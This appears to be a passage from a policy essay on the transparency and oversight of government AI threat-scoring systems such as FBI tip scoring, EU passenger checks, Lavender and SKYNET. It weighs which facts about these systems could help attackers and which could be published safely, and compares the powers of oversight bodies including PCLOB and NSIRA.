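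A longer list can still contain errors. GAO, the audit office of Congress, looked at two cybersecurity entries on the department's list and found that one was not AI and that nobody had checked whether it was. In a wider audit, GAO told 15 agencies to correct or complete their inventories.

The department has since become a weaker model of transparency. It posted its AI inventory update in July 2026, months after the deadline, and FedScoop (2026) reported that some of the changes raised more questions than they answered. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. The same month, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the department's chief AI officer could now waive any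 requirement in its AI policy, including those on prohibited uses.

Europe's figures on air passengers are more useful than any of these lists because they give the number of flags rather than the number of tools. An FBI entry could similarly give the number of tips scored in a year, the number of social media posts held back and, from a sample of those posts, the share that were real threats. The bureau could publish these figures without explaining how the model works.

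### Records requests, leaks, lawsuits and reverse engineering

Internal records can reveal more than official lists, which contain only what an agency is willing to make public. The FBI specialist's 2019 email about missed tips reveals more about the model's weaknesses than anything in the inventory, although the FBI blacked out part of the email. But people who request records can get only what somebody wrote down. Florida's police, for example, had no document to support their assurance that they had left terrorism scoring out of MATRIX, the shared police database.

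Leaks can reveal information that agencies would not release. The SKYNET slides are one of the few public sources of error rates for a terrorism-related score, but they date from 2012. A leaked document often lacks the context needed to settle disagreements about it, and its source is seldom free to answer questions. When reporting relies on anonymous witnesses, as it did for Lavender, readers also depend on the journalists to have checked the witnesses' accounts.

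Lawsuits require officials to answer. The challenge to the No Fly List produced a sworn account of how the FBI thinks about listing people, and Sageman's reports put the objections to it on the record. To sue, though, people usually have to know or suspect that a system has flagged them. Someone whom officers question at every border can guess this, but someone whose name moved up an analyst's list probably can't. A trial is also less likely to reveal the FBI's mobilisation scores because the FBI thinks prosecutors need not disclose them.

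Reverse engineering requires a copy of the software. Human Rights Watch had a copy of the app that officials carried in Xinjiang, so it could read the app's questions and rules directly rather than rely on descriptions. It could not learn from the app everything the central platform did with the answers. The FBI's tip model runs on the bureau's own systems, so outsiders have no copy to examine. Testing the model with invented tips would be a crime and would waste investigators' time, and the sender would never see the score.

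### Inspectors who can see the secrets

Oversight bodies with security clearance can examine the rules, read the files and publish what they are allowed to. Four of them show how much their powers differ. Each of the four has at most about a hundred staff to oversee agencies that employ thousands.

| Body | What it can do | One relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Investigates and advises, but cannot stop a programme | In 2014 it found no case in which the NSA's bulk phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States |
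| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Inspects services, and judges in the office can refuse many surveillance warrants | In 2019 the commissioner found serious failures in how MI5 stored and deleted data |
| The Dutch review committee, CTIVD | Mostly advises, with binding powers over some operations since 2024 | In 2022 it found too few legal safeguards for the services' automated searches of open sources |
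| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, NSIRA | Reviews and recommends, but cannot give orders | The border agency could not consistently justify the rules it used to pick out air passengers |

The Canadian finding is relevant to Europe because the rules are similar. Canada's border agency receives booking and passport data before a flight lands. Its officers write "scenarios", combinations of traits that they associate with a threat such as terrorism or smuggling. The traits can include age, sex and nationality. Software checks every passenger against the scenarios, and officers then review the matches.

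NSIRA accepted that the agency was using the data for purposes that customs law allows. But in some cases the agency could not show an adequate reason for relying on a particular trait in its scenarios, and its records were too thin to verify that all its choices followed the rules. NSIRA concluded that this created a risk of discrimination, though it did not prove that the agency had discriminated. Passengers could not have found this out themselves, because the scenarios are secret and an officer at the desk would not explain which one had matched.

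Even inspectors with access to secret material may not know where to look. A British tribunal held that MI5 had handled data unlawfully for years and had failed to tell the people who approved its warrants. The commissioner learned of the problem only when MI5 reported it. A judge's power to refuse a warrant is of limited use if the judge does not know what will happen to the data.

### How the American board lost its members

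The American board normally has five members. In January 2025 it published a report on how to improve parts of the terrorist watchlist process, according to The Record. Within days, President Trump removed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and the chair's term was ending. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members for a quorum.

According to The Record, the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, though staff could continue work it had already approved. A guest on Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* said the board had been examining facial recognition at airports for several years and could not issue its report. In 2024 the board had also asked for evidence on AI in counterterrorism, a subject closely related to the questions about threat scoring that outsiders cannot answer. In its reply, the privacy group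 EPIC (2024) urged the board to look at how intelligence agencies develop, buy and use all their AI systems.

The two members sued, and a judge ruled in May 2025 that the firings were illegal. But in July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court handling the case, gave little weight to the argument that the board would lose its quorum, because the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and had still blocked the return of their members. The court then put the appeal on hold pending a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

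According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the Supreme Court held in that case in June 2026 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the members of independent executive agencies. This makes the two members' position much harder to defend. They might still argue that their board is different because it investigates and advises, while the court's reasoning concerned a commission that "unquestionably exercises executive power". In November, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to side with them.

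The board has continued to publish, and in April 2026 its staff issued a report on Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The staff found that the programme was valuable and that compliance had improved, but warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching the data too rarely for information about Americans. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed the report as the work of one member loyal to the administration. The board replied that it was following rules it had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

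The staff may be right about Section 702, but readers cannot check the classified evidence, so they have to rely on the independence of those who did. They had some reason to trust a board with members from both parties, but have much less reason to trust a report, whatever its quality, from staff working under a single member after the president removed two colleagues.

### Which facts would help an attacker?

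Officials have two good reasons for secrecy. The first is that suspects who know what triggers a flag can change their behaviour. Hiran Jaradat, one of the Palestinians arrested over Facebook posts, said, for example, that he would be more careful about what he wrote. The second is that details of the data can expose an informer, an intercepted phone line or a company that cooperates.

Those reasons apply to some facts much more than others. Suppose that a service publishes the following figures for one year:

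- It scored 2 million messages.
- The software flagged 4,000 of them.
- Staff dropped 3,600 of those flags.
- A check of old cases suggested that the software misses about 30 per cent of real threats.

If a security service discloses that its system misses perhaps 30 per cent of attackers, someone planning an attack learns his rough chance of escaping notice, but not how to improve it. If the service instead reveals that a phrase of intention next to a violent verb raises the score, he can reword his message.

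| Fact | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|
| The features, their weights and the threshold | Yes, because he could adjust what he does |
| Which companies, phone lines or people supply the data | Yes, because he could avoid them, and sources could be in danger |
| Whether a particular person has a flag | Yes, during an investigation |
| How many people or messages the software scores | Hardly |
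| How many flags reviewers refuse | Hardly |
| The overall error rates | Very little |

The last row needs two qualifications. Publishing a very high miss rate might encourage someone who would otherwise have been too afraid of detection to attack, so a service could reasonably show the figure to inspectors first and publish it only after fixing the fault. Publishing figures for each group is also riskier than publishing totals. If a system missed 80 per cent of the women it should have found, a terrorist group could respond by sending a woman. Inspectors need those breakdowns to look for discrimination, but the public version could give only the totals. For a programme with three flags a year, it could combine the figures for several years.

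Governments already publish numbers of this kind. The EU has released its passenger figures, and US intelligence agencies report how often the FBI searches Section 702 data for information about Americans. The FBI did so more than 57,000 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025. A suspect cannot tell from these totals whether anyone searched for him, but the oversight board's staff used them to argue that the FBI had become too hesitant to search, and anyone who disagrees can use the same numbers to dispute that.

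Patel wrote that the FBI's AI translates with 80 per cent accuracy, so that linguists can concentrate on the other 20 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner. Translation is among the FBI's high-impact uses, and the bureau's inventory entries give no such figure. But the figure is not enough on its own. Unless the software can flag which fifth of its output is wrong, linguists have to check all of it. Patel also did not explain what counted as an error or which languages the figure covered.

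Keeping the rules secret also protects less than it seems to. An organised group can send members on several ordinary flights, see which of them officers stop, and choose one who always gets through. A lone actor has less opportunity to experiment, so hiding the features is most useful against lone actors, who are the hardest attackers to find. That is a fair argument for keeping the features secret, but not for withholding the number of wrong flags.

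In many cases, agencies may not publish figures on how well these systems work because they don't have them. The TSA lacked adequate measures of whether Quiet Skies worked, and some European passenger information units are rarely told what happened after they flagged someone. Such agencies should be required to measure their errors before anyone debates whether to publish the results.

### When the FBI cannot see inside either

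Suppliers keep code and training data secret for a different reason, to stop competitors from copying them. This can leave the agency that uses the software knowing little more about it than the public does. In a late 2024 audit, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI saw suppliers' lack of openness as a barrier to adopting AI. According to Biometric Update's account of the audit, suppliers may build AI into a product, and the FBI does not usually get the technical details it would need to verify this.

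The FBI cannot list AI that it does not know it has bought, so its inventory can be incomplete even if every official is honest. It also cannot explain to a court or a reviewer why a product ranked one person above another if the supplier will not explain the ranking to the FBI.

The danger of helping terrorists is a weak reason for this kind of secrecy. Naming a supplier might occasionally reveal a sensitive capability, in which case the agency can argue for secrecy about that particular product. A company's wish to protect its code is generally no reason to hide how often its product is wrong. A buyer can measure that without seeing the code, for example by running 1,000 old tips with known outcomes through the software and counting the mistakes. Under the White House memo, agencies should test in ways like this when they lack access to a model. They could also refuse to buy from companies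 that forbid publishing the results or will not let cleared inspectors examine the software.

### What outsiders know about the main systems

In this table, "known" means officials have confirmed something or investigators have examined the software. "Reported" covers leaks, unnamed sources and official claims that no records support.

| System | Known | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI tip scoring | Tips receive a score, and social media posts below a threshold do not go forward | It helped to prevent two school attacks | Error rates, the threshold and how many posts nobody reads |
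| EU passenger checks | The shares of passengers flagged and passed on in 2018 and 2019 | Individual successes chosen by national authorities | How many flags proved right, and how many dangerous passengers the software missed |
| French algorithms | The legal procedure, and that six were running in May 2026 | Some fell short of what the services hoped for | The number of alerts and of people identified |
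| Israel's search for lone attackers | It combined posts with facts such as age and home town | About 400 arrests and many more warnings | How many of those people would have attacked, and how many attackers it had flagged beforehand |
| Lavender | It exists and combines intelligence on suspected militants | Scores from 1 to 100, up to 37,000 names and checks lasting seconds | Actual review times, refusal rates and how many people died because of a wrong score |
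| SKYNET | The NSA has not published an account of it | Results of a 2012 test on Pakistani phone records | Whether the NSA used the scores in operations, and for what |
| Xinjiang platform | Many of the rules in the officials' app | More than 24,000 people flagged in one week, about two-thirds of whom the authorities detained | How many of them had any link to violence |
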